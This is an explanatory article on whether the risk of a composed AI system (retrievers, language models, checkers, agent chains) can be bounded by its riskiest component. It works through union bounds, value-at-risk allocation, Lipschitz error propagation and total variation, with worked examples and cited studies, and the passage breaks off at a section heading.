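# Can the risk of a composed AI system be bounded by its riskiest component?

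## What the maximum bound claims

Many AI products contain more than one model. An assistant on a pharmacy's website, for instance, may look up leaflets with a search program, write its reply with a language model, and have a second model check the reply for safety before a customer reads it. A *composed system* is a set of models, tools or checks, called *components*, whose outputs feed or select one another. AI researchers more often write "compound AI system", which AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) defines as a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or outside tools. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the same definition and adds that the term overlaps with "multi-agent system".

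Developers often test the components of an AI system one at a time, sometimes because different companies make them. One simple answer to how risky the whole system can be when every component has passed its own test is the *maximum bound*, the claim that the system is never riskier than its riskiest component. This claim is nearly trivial for at least one way of measuring risk, but for others it fails even with ordinary numbers.

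### An assistant with three components

Take the pharmacy assistant. A retriever f receives a customer's question and picks the most relevant passages from a store of leaflets. A writer model g receives the question together with those passages and drafts an answer. A checker c reads the draft and either releases it or blocks it. In function notation g∘f means "run f, then hand its output to g", so the whole assistant is c∘g∘f. (The retriever has to pass the question along with the passages, since the writer needs both.)

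*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compares language models with and without a retriever and describes the first two stages in more detail. The retriever returns a set of documents D, and the writer G produces the response r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where q is the question, i is an instruction such as "use only these documents", and ⊕ joins the pieces into one prompt. Without a retriever, the response is r = G(i′ ⊕ q), where i′ is a different instruction. The same model G receives different input in the two formulas, and much of the trouble with the maximum bound comes from that difference.

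So far the assistant is a *chain*, in which each component works on the output of the one before. Engineers also combine components in other ways. A *router* sends each question to one of several writers, perhaps a small, cheap model for opening hours and a larger one for drug interactions. In a *vote*, several writers answer the same question and the assistant returns the majority answer. Components may also have *shared tools*. If the writer and the checker both use the same drug database, one wrong entry can cause errors in both.

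### The maximum bound and the sum bound

Let R be a rule that assigns a number, the risk, to every component and every composed system, with larger numbers meaning more risk. For two components in a chain, the maximum bound is the inequality

R(g∘f) ≤ max(R(f), R(g)).

For n components f₁, …, fₙ and any way C of combining them, it becomes

R(C(f₁, …, fₙ)) ≤ max(R(f₁), …, R(fₙ)).

If the two-component bound still holds when one "component" is itself a chain, applying it repeatedly gives the bound for a chain of any length. For the pharmacy assistant, two applications give R(c∘g∘f) ≤ max(R(c), R(g∘f)) ≤ max(R(c), R(g), R(f)). If the retriever has a risk of 1%, the writer 2% and the checker 0.5%, then under the maximum bound, the assistant's risk is at most 2%.

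The *sum bound* is the weaker claim that R(C(f₁, …, fₙ)) ≤ R(f₁) + … + R(fₙ), which caps the same assistant's risk at 3.5%. Where risk is a probability, this is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, applies it to chains of AI decisions, such as classifying network traffic and then naming the type of attack. If each of K steps misses the right answer with probability at most α, the chance of a miss somewhere in the chain can be as large as Kα, so three steps at 10% can reach 30%. An operator who relies on the union bound to keep a three-step chain at 10% has to hold each step to about 3.3%, and Li points out that the agent must then refer many more cases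 to human analysts.

For non-negative risks, the maximum is never larger than the sum, so proving the maximum bound would also prove the sum bound, but the converse doesn't hold. With n equally risky components, the sum bound is n times the maximum bound, or fifty times for an agent that makes fifty equally risky model calls.

*CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk over time, qualifies even the sum bound. It assumes that total risk is at most the sum of three component risks plus an interaction term ε, and warns that ε may have to be estimated explicitly in complex systems.

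### Why the bound is attractive

The maximum bound is attractive first because it would make certificates reusable. A supplier could certify a writer model once at 2%, and anyone could then build it into any system whose other parts were no riskier, without testing the combination. This would suit a "downstream provider", which the EU's AI Act defines (on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) as a firm that integrates an AI model into its own system, whether the model is its own or another company's. Li describes the same situation, in which nobody can recalibrate the whole pipeline together because the stages come from different vendors or release cycles, or because the only surviving record is a log of passes and failures. Certificates for the separate parts may then be all there is to work with.

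Reuse does not require the maximum bound, though. In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) designs certificates for the stages of an AI coding pipeline. A developer can join two neighbouring certificates if both use the same definition of equivalence for intermediate results. The certificates can be reused, but their error bounds add, so each further stage uses up some of the allowed error.

In addition to reuse, the maximum bound would offer a limit that does not grow with the length of the pipeline. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that does grow, for d agents in a row that each have probability V₁ of returning a wrong result under attack. Assuming independent errors, it bounds the chain's failure probability by 1 − (1 − V₁)^d, which it describes as a coarse bound rather than a universal law. At V₁ = 5%, this bound is about 40% for ten agents, while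 the maximum bound would stay at 5% for any number of agents.

The bound is also intuitive, since a safe model reading safe documents seems to have no source of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) describes this as the conventional expectation: unless someone has poisoned the documents, there is little reason to suspect that a model with a retriever is more harmful than the model alone. An and colleagues had already cast doubt on this expectation by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with English Wikipedia as the document store. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions alone, and the retrieved documents contained harmful answers for 5.3%. With the retriever, the model gave unsafe answers to 9.2%.

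That is above both the larger of the two component figures and their sum, 5.6%. The result is consistent with Boole's inequality, which is a theorem, because the 0.3% was measured with no documents in the model's prompt, a condition that never occurs inside the composed system. A component's *in-system failure rate*, meaning how often it fails on the inputs it receives from the other components, can be very different from its score on a separate test set. R(g) in the maximum bound is therefore ambiguous until someone states the inputs on which g was tested. An and colleagues' numbers are evidence against the bound when R(g) is measured once on a standard set, which is the reading that would make certificates reusable.

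### Which number counts as risk

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It does not specify how to combine the two, and whether the maximum bound holds may depend on the method used.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions without the checker. On 10 of them the retriever fetches an outdated leaflet, with a loss of 3 on some scale of harm. On 10 others the writer misstates a dose, with a loss of 5. Suppose also that the assistant's loss on each question is the larger of the two component losses. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses this rule for AI agents that work in sequence. In one of its examples, a drone flies through several rooms, the loss reflects how close it came to an obstacle, and the loss for the whole flight is the loss in the worst room. In another, two agents fetch statistics and then write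 a script to plot them, and the loss is the larger of the two agents' amounts of invented information.

| Measure of risk | Retriever | Writer | Assistant | Maximum bound | Sum bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a failure | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1%, fails | 2%, holds |
| Expected loss per question | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05, fails | 0.08, holds |
| Worst-case severity | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5, holds | 8, holds |
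| Value-at-risk at 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0, fails | 0, fails |
| Expected loss in the worst 1.5% of cases | 2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.3, fails | 5.3, holds |

The maximum bound holds only in the row for worst-case severity. If the loss in every run is the largest component loss in that run, then the largest loss over all runs is the largest loss that any component ever incurs. However, worst-case severity is often the least informative measure. A language model that can in principle produce any text has a worst case near the top of any scale of harm, so the bound establishes only that the harm is at most catastrophic.

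The maximum rule holds for each single run, but it fails for probability and expected loss. The two components go wrong on different questions, so their bad runs add up.

The last two rows use measures that Shabadi and Alur take from finance and control theory. *Value-at-risk* at level α is the smallest loss that the system does not exceed on at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. Each component is harmless on 99% of questions, above the required 98.5%, so each has a value-at-risk of 0. The assistant is harmless on only 98% and has a value-at-risk of 3. *Conditional value-at-risk* averages the loss over the worst fraction α of runs.

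For value-at-risk, Shabadi and Alur do prove an inequality with a maximum on its right-hand side, and it is the nearest thing to the maximum bound in work on AI agents:

VaR_α(max(L₁, …, Lₘ)) ≤ maxᵢ VaR_αᵢ(Lᵢ), where α₁ + … + αₘ = α.

The condition on the αᵢ requires each component to meet a stricter level than the system, because all the components share a single budget of bad runs and the proof uses the union bound. In the pharmacy example, an engineer could allocate 0.5% to the retriever and 1% to the writer. Their values-at-risk at those levels are 3 and 0, and the maximum, 3, is exactly the assistant's value-at-risk. The bound depends on the system's length through the probabilities rather than the losses. With a hundred components and an even split, each would have to meet a level a hundred times stricter than the whole system's.

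Finally, risk can mean a distance from intended behaviour. A common measure is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two systems give to the same event. If the intended assistant would recommend a doctor's visit in 30% of cases and the real one does so in 24%, the distance between them is at least 0.06. Much of the relevant mathematics uses distances, and its terms are easy to misread.

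### Three uses of "non-expansive"

A *non-expansive map* is a function that never increases the distance between two inputs: d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ d(x, y). Priami proves a property of this kind for any pipeline stage that treats equivalent inputs equivalently. In a worked example, two prompts for a sorting program lead to task specifications that differ by 0.05. The difference shrinks to 0.0275 in the generated code's behaviour and to 0.005 in the checker's verdicts.

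This property limits how a stage passes on differences that reach it, but not the errors that the stage adds. Suppose two stages should each return a number unchanged, but each adds 1. Both are non-expansive, since adding 1 to two numbers doesn't change the gap between them. Each stage is off by 1, and the chain is off by 2. Non-expansive maps give a sum bound, so Priami's error budget for imperfect stages is a sum.

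Process theory, the branch of computer science that models systems as interacting and partly random processes, applies the same word to ways of combining things. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, measure how far two processes differ in behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Let C be an operator, meaning a way of combining processes, and replace each part sᵢ by another process tᵢ. C is a *non-expansive operator* if

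d(C(s₁, …, sₙ), C(t₁, …, tₙ)) ≤ d(s₁, t₁) + … + d(sₙ, tₙ).

The operator is *non-extensive* if the right-hand side can be the maximum of those distances instead of their sum. If sᵢ is a component as built and tᵢ is the same component as intended, the non-extensive inequality is the maximum bound, with distance from intended behaviour as the measure of risk. Gebler and colleagues trace "non-expansive" in this sense to work from 2004 and "non-extensive" to work from 2013. They show that a choice between two processes is non-extensive, but running one after the other is not.

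In a third, looser use, "non-expansive" refers to the maximum bound itself, meaning that composition does not expand risk. But a theorem that an operator is non-expansive in the process-theory sense establishes only the sum bound, and anyone who cites it for the maximum bound has misread it. The mistake is easy to make because the sum and the maximum are equal for an operator with a single part, so the two process-theory properties can differ only when an operator combines several parts.

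### A proposition without an author

The general maximum bound for AI systems has no recognised author or standard proof, but several works come close to it. Shabadi and Alur use the maximum within each run but need the union bound across runs. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) conclude from experiments with coding agents that the weakest agent determines the safety of the system. Their conclusion resembles the maximum bound, but it rests on measurements rather than a proof.

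Other authors openly doubt the bound. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists guarantees for combined systems as an open problem, on the grounds that defences that perform well in isolation rarely compose. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, so checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee for the whole. That theorem concerns what agents can do, not how often they fail or how much damage a failure causes. It rules out the maximum bound as a general law of safety, but the bound could still hold for a particular measure of risk and a particular way of combining components. Each such case needs its own proof or counterexample.

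## Failure probabilities in a chain of components

Take the pharmacy assistant without its checker, and suppose that a customer gets a bad answer whenever the retriever fetches the wrong leaflet or the writer misreads the right one. This is a chain that fails whenever any component fails. For a chain of n components, let Fᵢ be the event that component i fails in a given run, and let its probability pᵢ be the component's in-system failure rate. Then

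max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(some component fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The left side holds because the chain fails whenever any component fails, so it fails at least as often as its worst component. The right side, the sum bound, holds because adding up the pᵢ counts every failed run at least once, and a run with three failures three times, so the sum can't be less than the chain's failure probability. Both bounds hold however the failures depend on each other. Mathematicians call them the Boole–Fréchet inequalities.

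The largest component risk stands on the left, so for this kind of chain it is a floor under the system's risk. The maximum bound needs it to be a ceiling. It can be both only if the chain's risk equals the largest component risk exactly, which happens when the other components fail only in runs where the worst component fails too. The proverb about the weakest link is thus half right: a chain is never stronger than its weakest link, but it is usually weaker. (Harm in runs where no component fails would come on top of all this.)

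Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state the same inequalities in terms of success rates and prove that tightening either bound requires more information. They also point out that the guaranteed success rate falls quickly. If four components each succeed 75% of the time, their failure rates add up to 100%, and the chain's guaranteed success rate is zero.

### Ten components that each fail 1% of the time

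Suppose ten components each fail in 100 of 10,000 runs. If they all fail in the same 100 runs, the chain fails 1% of the time. If no two ever fail in the same run, it fails in 1,000 runs, or 10%. If the failures are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ and fails 9.56% of the time.

| Components, each failing 1% of the time | Failures coincide | Failures independent | Failures never coincide |
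|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.56% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

When failures are rare and independent, the chain's failure probability is very close to the sum bound. The difference is at most half the square of the sum, which is half a percentage point for ten components that each fail in 1% of runs. Even a large shared cause doesn't bring the chain's failure probability down near the largest component risk. Suppose half of each component's failures come from one shared outage, which hits all ten components in 0.5% of runs, and the other half never coincide. The chain then fails in 0.5% + 10 × 0.5% = 5.5% of runs, more than five times as often as any single component.

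Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, applies the sum bound to a system in which one language model plans a database query and another puts the result into words. Zhang notes that the bound still holds when the two models are correlated, though correlation makes it loose. If the component rates are themselves upper limits estimated from data, *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proves that the chance of at least one limit being wrong is no more than the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, even if the components are not independent.

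Zhang also warns that when a system declines to answer some requests, an error bound over all requests does not carry over to the answers it releases. If at most 5% of requests go wrong but the system answers only a quarter of all requests, up to 20% of the released answers could be wrong.

### How much overlap helps

For two components, the exact failure rate of the chain is p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail). The more often the failures coincide, the fewer runs they spoil, so positive dependence helps a chain. (It hurts a vote, which relies on some components being right when others are wrong.) Li writes the overlap in terms of the correlation ρ between the two failures:

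P(some component fails) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the two rates are equal, ρ is the fraction of the way that the chain's failure rate lies from the independent figure down to the maximum. In Li's two-stage pipeline for network traffic, the correlation averaged 0.30 across datasets and models. With that correlation, two stages that each fail 5% of the time give a chain that fails 8.3% of the time, compared with 9.75% under independence and 5% under the maximum bound.

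Bhardwaj and colleagues found a much stronger overlap. In 18,000 test missions, one agent handed its work to a second, and fixed rules scored both. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. The sum p₁ + p₂ is therefore 1.9 times the chain's failure rate, and the larger of the two is at least 95% of that rate. This means the chain fails at most about 1.05 times as often as its worse agent.

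The maximum bound is nearly right for that pair only because the two agents fail on almost the same missions. When the experimenters put a different model in the second role, the association between the agents' failures dropped significantly. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no further detectable difference. So for given failure rates, a more varied chain is further from the maximum bound.

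With three or more components, knowing how often each pair fails together is no longer enough to determine how often the chain fails. Li constructs two cases in which three steps each fail half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. The chain fails 73% of the time in the first case, where most failed runs contain two failures, and 96% of the time in the second, where most contain only one.

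Pairwise data can still tighten the sum bound. Li links the components into a tree, so that n − 1 links connect all n of them without a loop, and subtracts the overlap on each link:

P(some component fails) ≤ Σ pᵢ − Σ P(Fᵢ and Fⱼ), with the second sum over the linked pairs.

For the ten components whose failures all coincide, this gives 10% − 9 × 1% = 1%, which is exact. Subtracting the overlaps of all 45 pairs would give −35%, which is why the links must not form loops. For Li's three steps, the bound is 150% − 2 × 27% = 96%, which is too high in the first case and exact in the second.

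### Multiplying success rates

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the success rates of its parts. With ordinary success rates, this is reliable only if the failures are independent. The *chain rule* of probability gives a product that is always exact:

P(all components succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where qₖ is the probability that component k succeeds given that components 1 to k − 1 have all succeeded. In the ten-component example, if the failures coincide, then q₁ = 99% and every later factor is 100%, so the product is 99%. If they never coincide, the factors are 99/100, 98/99, 97/98 and so on down to 90/91, and the product is 90%.

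Conditional failure rates therefore make better certificates than ordinary ones. Li proves that if component k fails with probability at most αₖ in runs where every earlier component has succeeded, the chain fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ), even if the failures are dependent. The 9.56% for ten components is then a valid ceiling. However, an ordinary guarantee is averaged over all runs, so it does not show how often a component fails in those runs alone.

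*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterexample with one fair coin and two steps to show that multiplying the steps' ordinary success rates can give the wrong rate for the chain. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a success rate of one half and the product is a quarter, but the chain succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the rates and their product are the same, but the chain never succeeds.

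They also bound the error. Let sₖ be the ordinary success rate of step k. Then

|P(all steps succeed) − s₁s₂…sₙ| ≤ |q₂ − s₂| + … + |qₙ − sₙ|.

Each gap on the right has an exact formula:

qₖ − sₖ = ρₖ √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that the first k − 1 steps all succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and the success of step k. Long chains are hard to predict because the last factor grows as Rₖ₋₁ falls. It is 1/3 when Rₖ₋₁ is 90% and 2 when Rₖ₋₁ is 20%, so a correlation that has little effect early in a run can have six times that effect later.

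Lin and colleagues measured these quantities in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A step counted as correct if it did not lengthen the shortest remaining plan found by the simulator's built-in planner. Multiplying the step success rates gave a predicted probability of 49.0% that the agent would make no errors through step 20, while the measured probability was 62.2%. The gap of 13.2 points was within the theoretical limit of 23.3. By step 50, the predicted probability was 13.9% and the measured probability was 27.4%. The limit had grown to 75.7 points, too wide to be of much use.

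Multiplication was too pessimistic in that experiment, which is the safer direction for a chain. Wrong component figures can cause much larger errors. In another of their experiments, an agent answered chains of four unrelated questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The product of those confidences greatly overestimated the chance that all four answers were right. In the condition where errors were measurably correlated, the effect of compounded overconfidence was 0.468 on the probability scale, compared with 0.048 for dependence between the answers.

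Both the floor and the product also assume that no later step repairs an earlier failure. But of the 201 ALFWorld episodes in which this agent made an error, 10% still ended in success. If recovery is common, a system can fail less often than its worst component.

### Expected loss and value-at-risk

Zhang observes that the union bound combines the probabilities of errors, not their sizes. When sizes matter, let Lᵢ be the loss from component i in a run, and let the chain's loss be the largest of them. In every run, max(L₁, …, Lₙ) is at least Lᵢ, and averaging over runs preserves the inequality:

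E[max(L₁, …, Lₙ)] ≥ max(E[L₁], …, E[Lₙ]).

If the chain's loss is the largest of its components' losses, its expected loss is again at least the largest component risk. The two are equal only if the same component has the largest loss, or ties for it, in practically every run. For non-negative losses, the chain's expected loss is also at most the sum of the component risks, because the largest of several non-negative numbers is at most their sum. If losses add up instead, so that the chain's loss is L₁ + … + Lₙ, its expected loss equals the sum of the component risks, and the maximum bound fails if two or more components have a positive expected loss.

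Value-at-risk has the same lower bound but not the same upper bound. Suppose two agents each lose 1 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. Since 4% is below 5%, each has a value-at-risk of 0 at the 5% level. If their failures never coincide, at least one agent fails in 8% of runs, and if the failures are independent, in 7.84%. Both figures exceed 5%, so the pair's value-at-risk is 1. It stays at 0 only if the two fail together in at least 3% of runs.

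The sum bound also fails here, since 0 + 0 = 0, and it would still fail if the loss were a million instead of 1. No multiple of the two component figures could bound the pair's risk.

Shabadi and Alur's rule makes value-at-risk usable by dividing the tail probability α among the components, giving component i a share αᵢ. If v is the largest of the component values-at-risk at these levels, then component i loses more than v with probability at most αᵢ, so the probability that any component loses more than v is at most α. For the pair of agents, no split of 5% gives both the required 4%, so the rule correctly returns 1.

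### Choosing the least risky path

Shabadi and Alur use this rule to choose among many possible chains. They represent the options as a graph in which each arrow is an agent and each path from start to goal is a sequence of agents that could complete the task. They then look for the path with the smallest value-at-risk. Testing every path separately can take too long because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

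The BucketedVaR algorithm divides α into d equal portions and works through the graph from the start. For each point in the graph, and each amount of α that a path might have used by then, it stores the best path so far, an estimate of that path's value-at-risk, and n sample states that the system could be in after that path. To extend a path, it runs the next agent from those n states and takes the loss quantile that matches the agent's share of α. The new estimate is the larger of this quantile and the path's earlier estimate. When several paths reach the same point having used the same amount of α, the algorithm keeps the one with the smallest estimate. The running time grows with n, (d + 1)² and the square of the number of points, so it stays manageable on large graphs.

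Each agent starts from the states the earlier agents left the system in, so the algorithm measures each agent on its real inputs. That makes the estimates more trustworthy, but it rules out reusing certificates that suppliers issued separately.

Two theorems describe the accuracy of the estimate. The first does not assume independence, and guarantees with high probability that the estimate is not too low, apart from an allowance for sampling error. The allowance can be large. In the 16-Rooms benchmark, with 13 points, 100 portions and 10,000 samples, it is about 0.39 at 95% confidence. For α = 10%, the theorem then guarantees only that the estimate covers about 51% of runs, short of the 90% target.

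The second theorem, which does require independent losses, limits how cautious the estimate can be. As the numbers of samples and portions increase, the estimate rises no higher than the (1 − α + α²/2)-quantile of the loss on the best path. For α = 10%, it covers at most 90.5% of runs instead of 90%. The difference is small because, as in the ten-component example, the union bound is almost exact for small independent risks.

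Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on four simulated control tasks, with agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than language models. They compared it with a baseline that examined every path, and checked both on 10,000 fresh runs. These are the results for α = 10%:

| Benchmark | Loss | BucketedVaR estimate | Baseline estimate | Fresh runs within the BucketedVaR estimate (target 90%) |
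|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | closeness to obstacles | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.77% |
| 16-Rooms | shortfall in reaching targets and avoiding obstacles | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.24% |
| Fetch | the same, for a robot arm | 0.3483 | 0.3393 | 90.92% |
| BoxRelay | time steps spent carrying a box | 176 | 175 | 90.90% |

The algorithm chose the same path as the baseline in every benchmark, and its estimates were far better than the first theorem alone would guarantee. The division of α mattered. On the eight-agent path in 16-Rooms, individual agents received between 0% and 2.3%, whereas an even split would have given each 1.25%. The estimates also stayed tight on paths of up to 40 agents, built by repeating the same eight with independent runs.

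Independence is the weaker part of the argument. Shabadi and Alur defend it by arguing that losses such as safety violations depend on an agent's behaviour and not directly on its success at the task. But in BoxRelay, an agent that takes over a box also inherits the previous agent's step count. Their losses therefore can't be independent, although the estimate was still close.

To test dependence directly, they built artificial paths in which each agent's loss mixes a random variable shared by all agents, with weight ρ, and a private one. The estimates remained reasonable up to ρ = 0.5. This is weaker dependence than the value of ρ suggests, because the correlation between two agents' losses is ρ², or 0.25. At ρ = 1 the approximation broke down and overestimated the risk. All agents then have the same loss in every run, so the path is exactly as risky as any one of them and the maximum bound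 holds. BucketedVaR still divides α among the agents. On a path of ten agents with an even split, it would return the loss that the path exceeds in 1% of runs instead of 10%.

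## Errors that pass from one component to the next

A failure probability measures how often a component fails, but many errors vary in size. Suppose one component reads a child's weight from a medical record and the next multiplies it by 15 mg per kilogram to get a dose. If the first is off by 2 kg, the dose is off by 30 mg, even though the second component multiplied correctly. To track such errors through a chain, we can define risk as the distance between the actual output and the intended one. Whether the maximum bound holds then depends on how much each component can enlarge a difference in its input.

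### Adding up the deviations

Let t₁, …, tₙ be the stages of a chain as intended and s₁, …, sₙ the same stages as built. Write zᵢ for the intended result after stage i, yᵢ for the actual result, and eᵢ = d(yᵢ, zᵢ) for the distance between them. Both chains start from the same input, so e₀ = 0. The derivation needs two assumptions. First, given the same input, the outputs of sᵢ and tᵢ differ by at most εᵢ. Second, tᵢ has *Lipschitz constant* Kᵢ, meaning that the distance between its outputs for any two inputs is at most Kᵢ times the distance between those inputs.

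The trick is to compare both results with tᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), which is what the intended stage would have done with the actual input. By the triangle inequality,

eᵢ = d(sᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), tᵢ(zᵢ₋₁)) ≤ d(sᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), tᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)) + d(tᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), tᵢ(zᵢ₋₁)) ≤ εᵢ + Kᵢeᵢ₋₁.

The first term is the stage's own error and the second is the error it inherited. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives e₁ ≤ ε₁, then e₂ ≤ ε₂ + K₂ε₁, then e₃ ≤ ε₃ + K₃ε₂ + K₃K₂ε₁, and in general

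eₙ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ ∏_{j>i} Kⱼ.

Each stage's error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the stages after it. Here is the bound for five stages that each have an error of 0.01:

| Lipschitz constant of every stage | After stage 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0175 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 |
| K = 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| K = 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

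A chain can reach exactly the deviations in the table if every stage should multiply a number by K but also adds 0.01. The maximum bound would be 0.01 throughout, so it fails in all three rows. With non-expansive stages (K = 1), the component errors add up. Contracting stages give a smaller deviation. With K = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02 however long the chain is, but that limit is still twice the largest component error.

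The table assumes equal errors. If the worst error so far is M, stage i keeps the total within M whenever εᵢ ≤ (1 − Kᵢ)M. For example, with K = 0.5, a first stage with an error of 0.01 and later stages with errors of 0.005 keep the total within 0.01. The maximum bound can therefore hold under contraction if later stages are more accurate than the worst one by a large enough margin. If a later stage has the largest error itself, the bound holds only if that stage removes all the error passed to it.

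An engineer can also use the constants to decide where to focus effort. With K = 2, the first stage accounts for 0.16 of the final 0.31 and the last for only 0.01. With K = 0.5, the last stage accounts for more than half of the total.

### Which inputs the errors refer to

In this derivation, εᵢ has to hold for yᵢ₋₁, the input that the earlier stages actually deliver. In-system failure rates pose the same difficulty, and neural networks make it worse. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network made of piecewise-linear parts continues in a straight line beyond its training data, so its error diverges wherever the true function curves. A small deviation in one stage can therefore push the next stage's input outside the region where anyone measured that stage's error.

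A variant of the proof avoids this problem by comparing both results with sᵢ(zᵢ₋₁), the actual stage run on the intended input. The error bound then only has to hold on intended inputs, which a supplier could put in a test set. But Kᵢ must now limit how much the *actual* stage amplifies differences between its inputs, which is hard to establish for a language model.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) shows how far a bound on accumulated error can exceed the error observed. Andric used the proof checker Lean to prove such a bound and applied it to TinyLlama, a small open language model made of 22 transformer blocks that run in sequence. Copying the blocks into an explicit format had introduced small numerical errors. For five of the blocks, the best available upper limits on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how much a block can amplify a change in its input, were between about 160,000 and 600,000.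 The first block's error was only 0.002, but carrying it through the other four gives a limit of about 6 × 10¹⁸. The largest deviation Andric observed was about 2.13.

The actual stretching was much less than the limits allow, but still well above 1. When Andric weakened part of one block, a deviation of 4.26 there grew about tenfold, to 42.23, by the end of the model.

### Whether later stages erase errors

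*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) suggests that language-model stages often don't correct the errors they receive when they have no other source of information. If they usually did, the effective constants would be small. In the paper's experiments, each agent after the first saw only its predecessor's output. After a single fault at the first stage, the pipeline kept between 23% and 67% of its fault-free performance, depending on the model.

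Errors can also become harder to detect without becoming smaller. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false statements at the start of a financial-analysis pipeline with four agents. Later agents turned wrong figures into calculations, then into prose, and finally into approved conclusions. GPT-4o, used as a detector, caught 72.0% of the errors after the first stage but only 50.9% after the fourth, and 23.7% reached the final output undetected. With the same verification tools, the error survival rate was 16.2% with checks between stages and 58.4% with a check only at the end. In terms of the bound, a check between stages reduces eᵢ before later stages process it.

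When outputs feed several later agents instead of one, a single constant per stage is too crude. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes each agent's response by a matrix, so that different kinds of discrepancy can grow at different rates. It then carries the discrepancies forward along the connections used in a run, so an early error contributes through every route it takes to the output. The resulting scores predict how strongly a system responds to planted errors, which differs from the probability that it fails at a task.

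### Random stages and total variation

A language model that samples its answers doesn't return one output for each input. It is a *Markov kernel*, a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. For such stages a natural distance is total variation, the largest gap in any event's probability. For distributions α and β over a finite set it equals

TV(α, β) = ½ Σᵤ |α(u) − β(u)|.

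If the intended assistant answers in 60% of cases, refers the customer to a doctor in 30% and declines in 10%, and the actual assistant does so in 64%, 24% and 12%, the rates differ by 4, 6 and 2 percentage points. The distance is half the sum of these differences, which is 6 points, or 0.06.

No Markov kernel can increase total variation distance. If a stage produces a given output event with probability k(x) on input x, then the event's probabilities under two input distributions μ and ν differ by Σₓ (μ(x) − ν(x))k(x). Since k(x) lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most TV(μ, ν), which it reaches when k is 1 wherever μ exceeds ν and 0 elsewhere. Every stage therefore has K ≤ 1, so the K = 2 row of the table can't occur.

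This guarantee is weaker than it looks because total variation distance ignores how similar two inputs are. Two prompts that differ by one comma are already at distance 1, the largest possible value, so even a stage that reacts wildly to the comma cannot increase the distance.

The errors of the stages still add up. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) derives the sum for a chain of random steps and a compiled approximation of it, assuming only that the steps are Markov kernels. If the intended steps contract by at least a fixed factor, the total levels off as the chain gets longer, as it does in the K = 0.5 row. This leveling off is guaranteed only when each step's error is measured on the inputs that the approximate chain produces. If the errors are measured on the intended inputs, only the sum is guaranteed, because a compiled step might not contract when its inputs have drifted.

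The sum bound can be tightened slightly, but not to the largest component error. Two distributions at distance ε can be sampled together so that the samples differ with probability exactly ε. Following such paired samples through the chain shows that the final distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ). Suppose two stages should pass an answer on unchanged, but each independently replaces it with its own error message in 1% of runs. The final distance is then 1.99%, which equals this bound and is almost twice the 1% error of either stage.

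Even models with identical weights can have a positive ε. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, point out that two serving programs can produce meaningfully different distributions from the same weights because they differ in, for example, how they group requests or round numbers. They give methods for estimating the distance between these distributions. A supplier's certificate therefore applies to a model as served in a particular way, not just to its weights.

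### GenOS and equivalence relative to an observer

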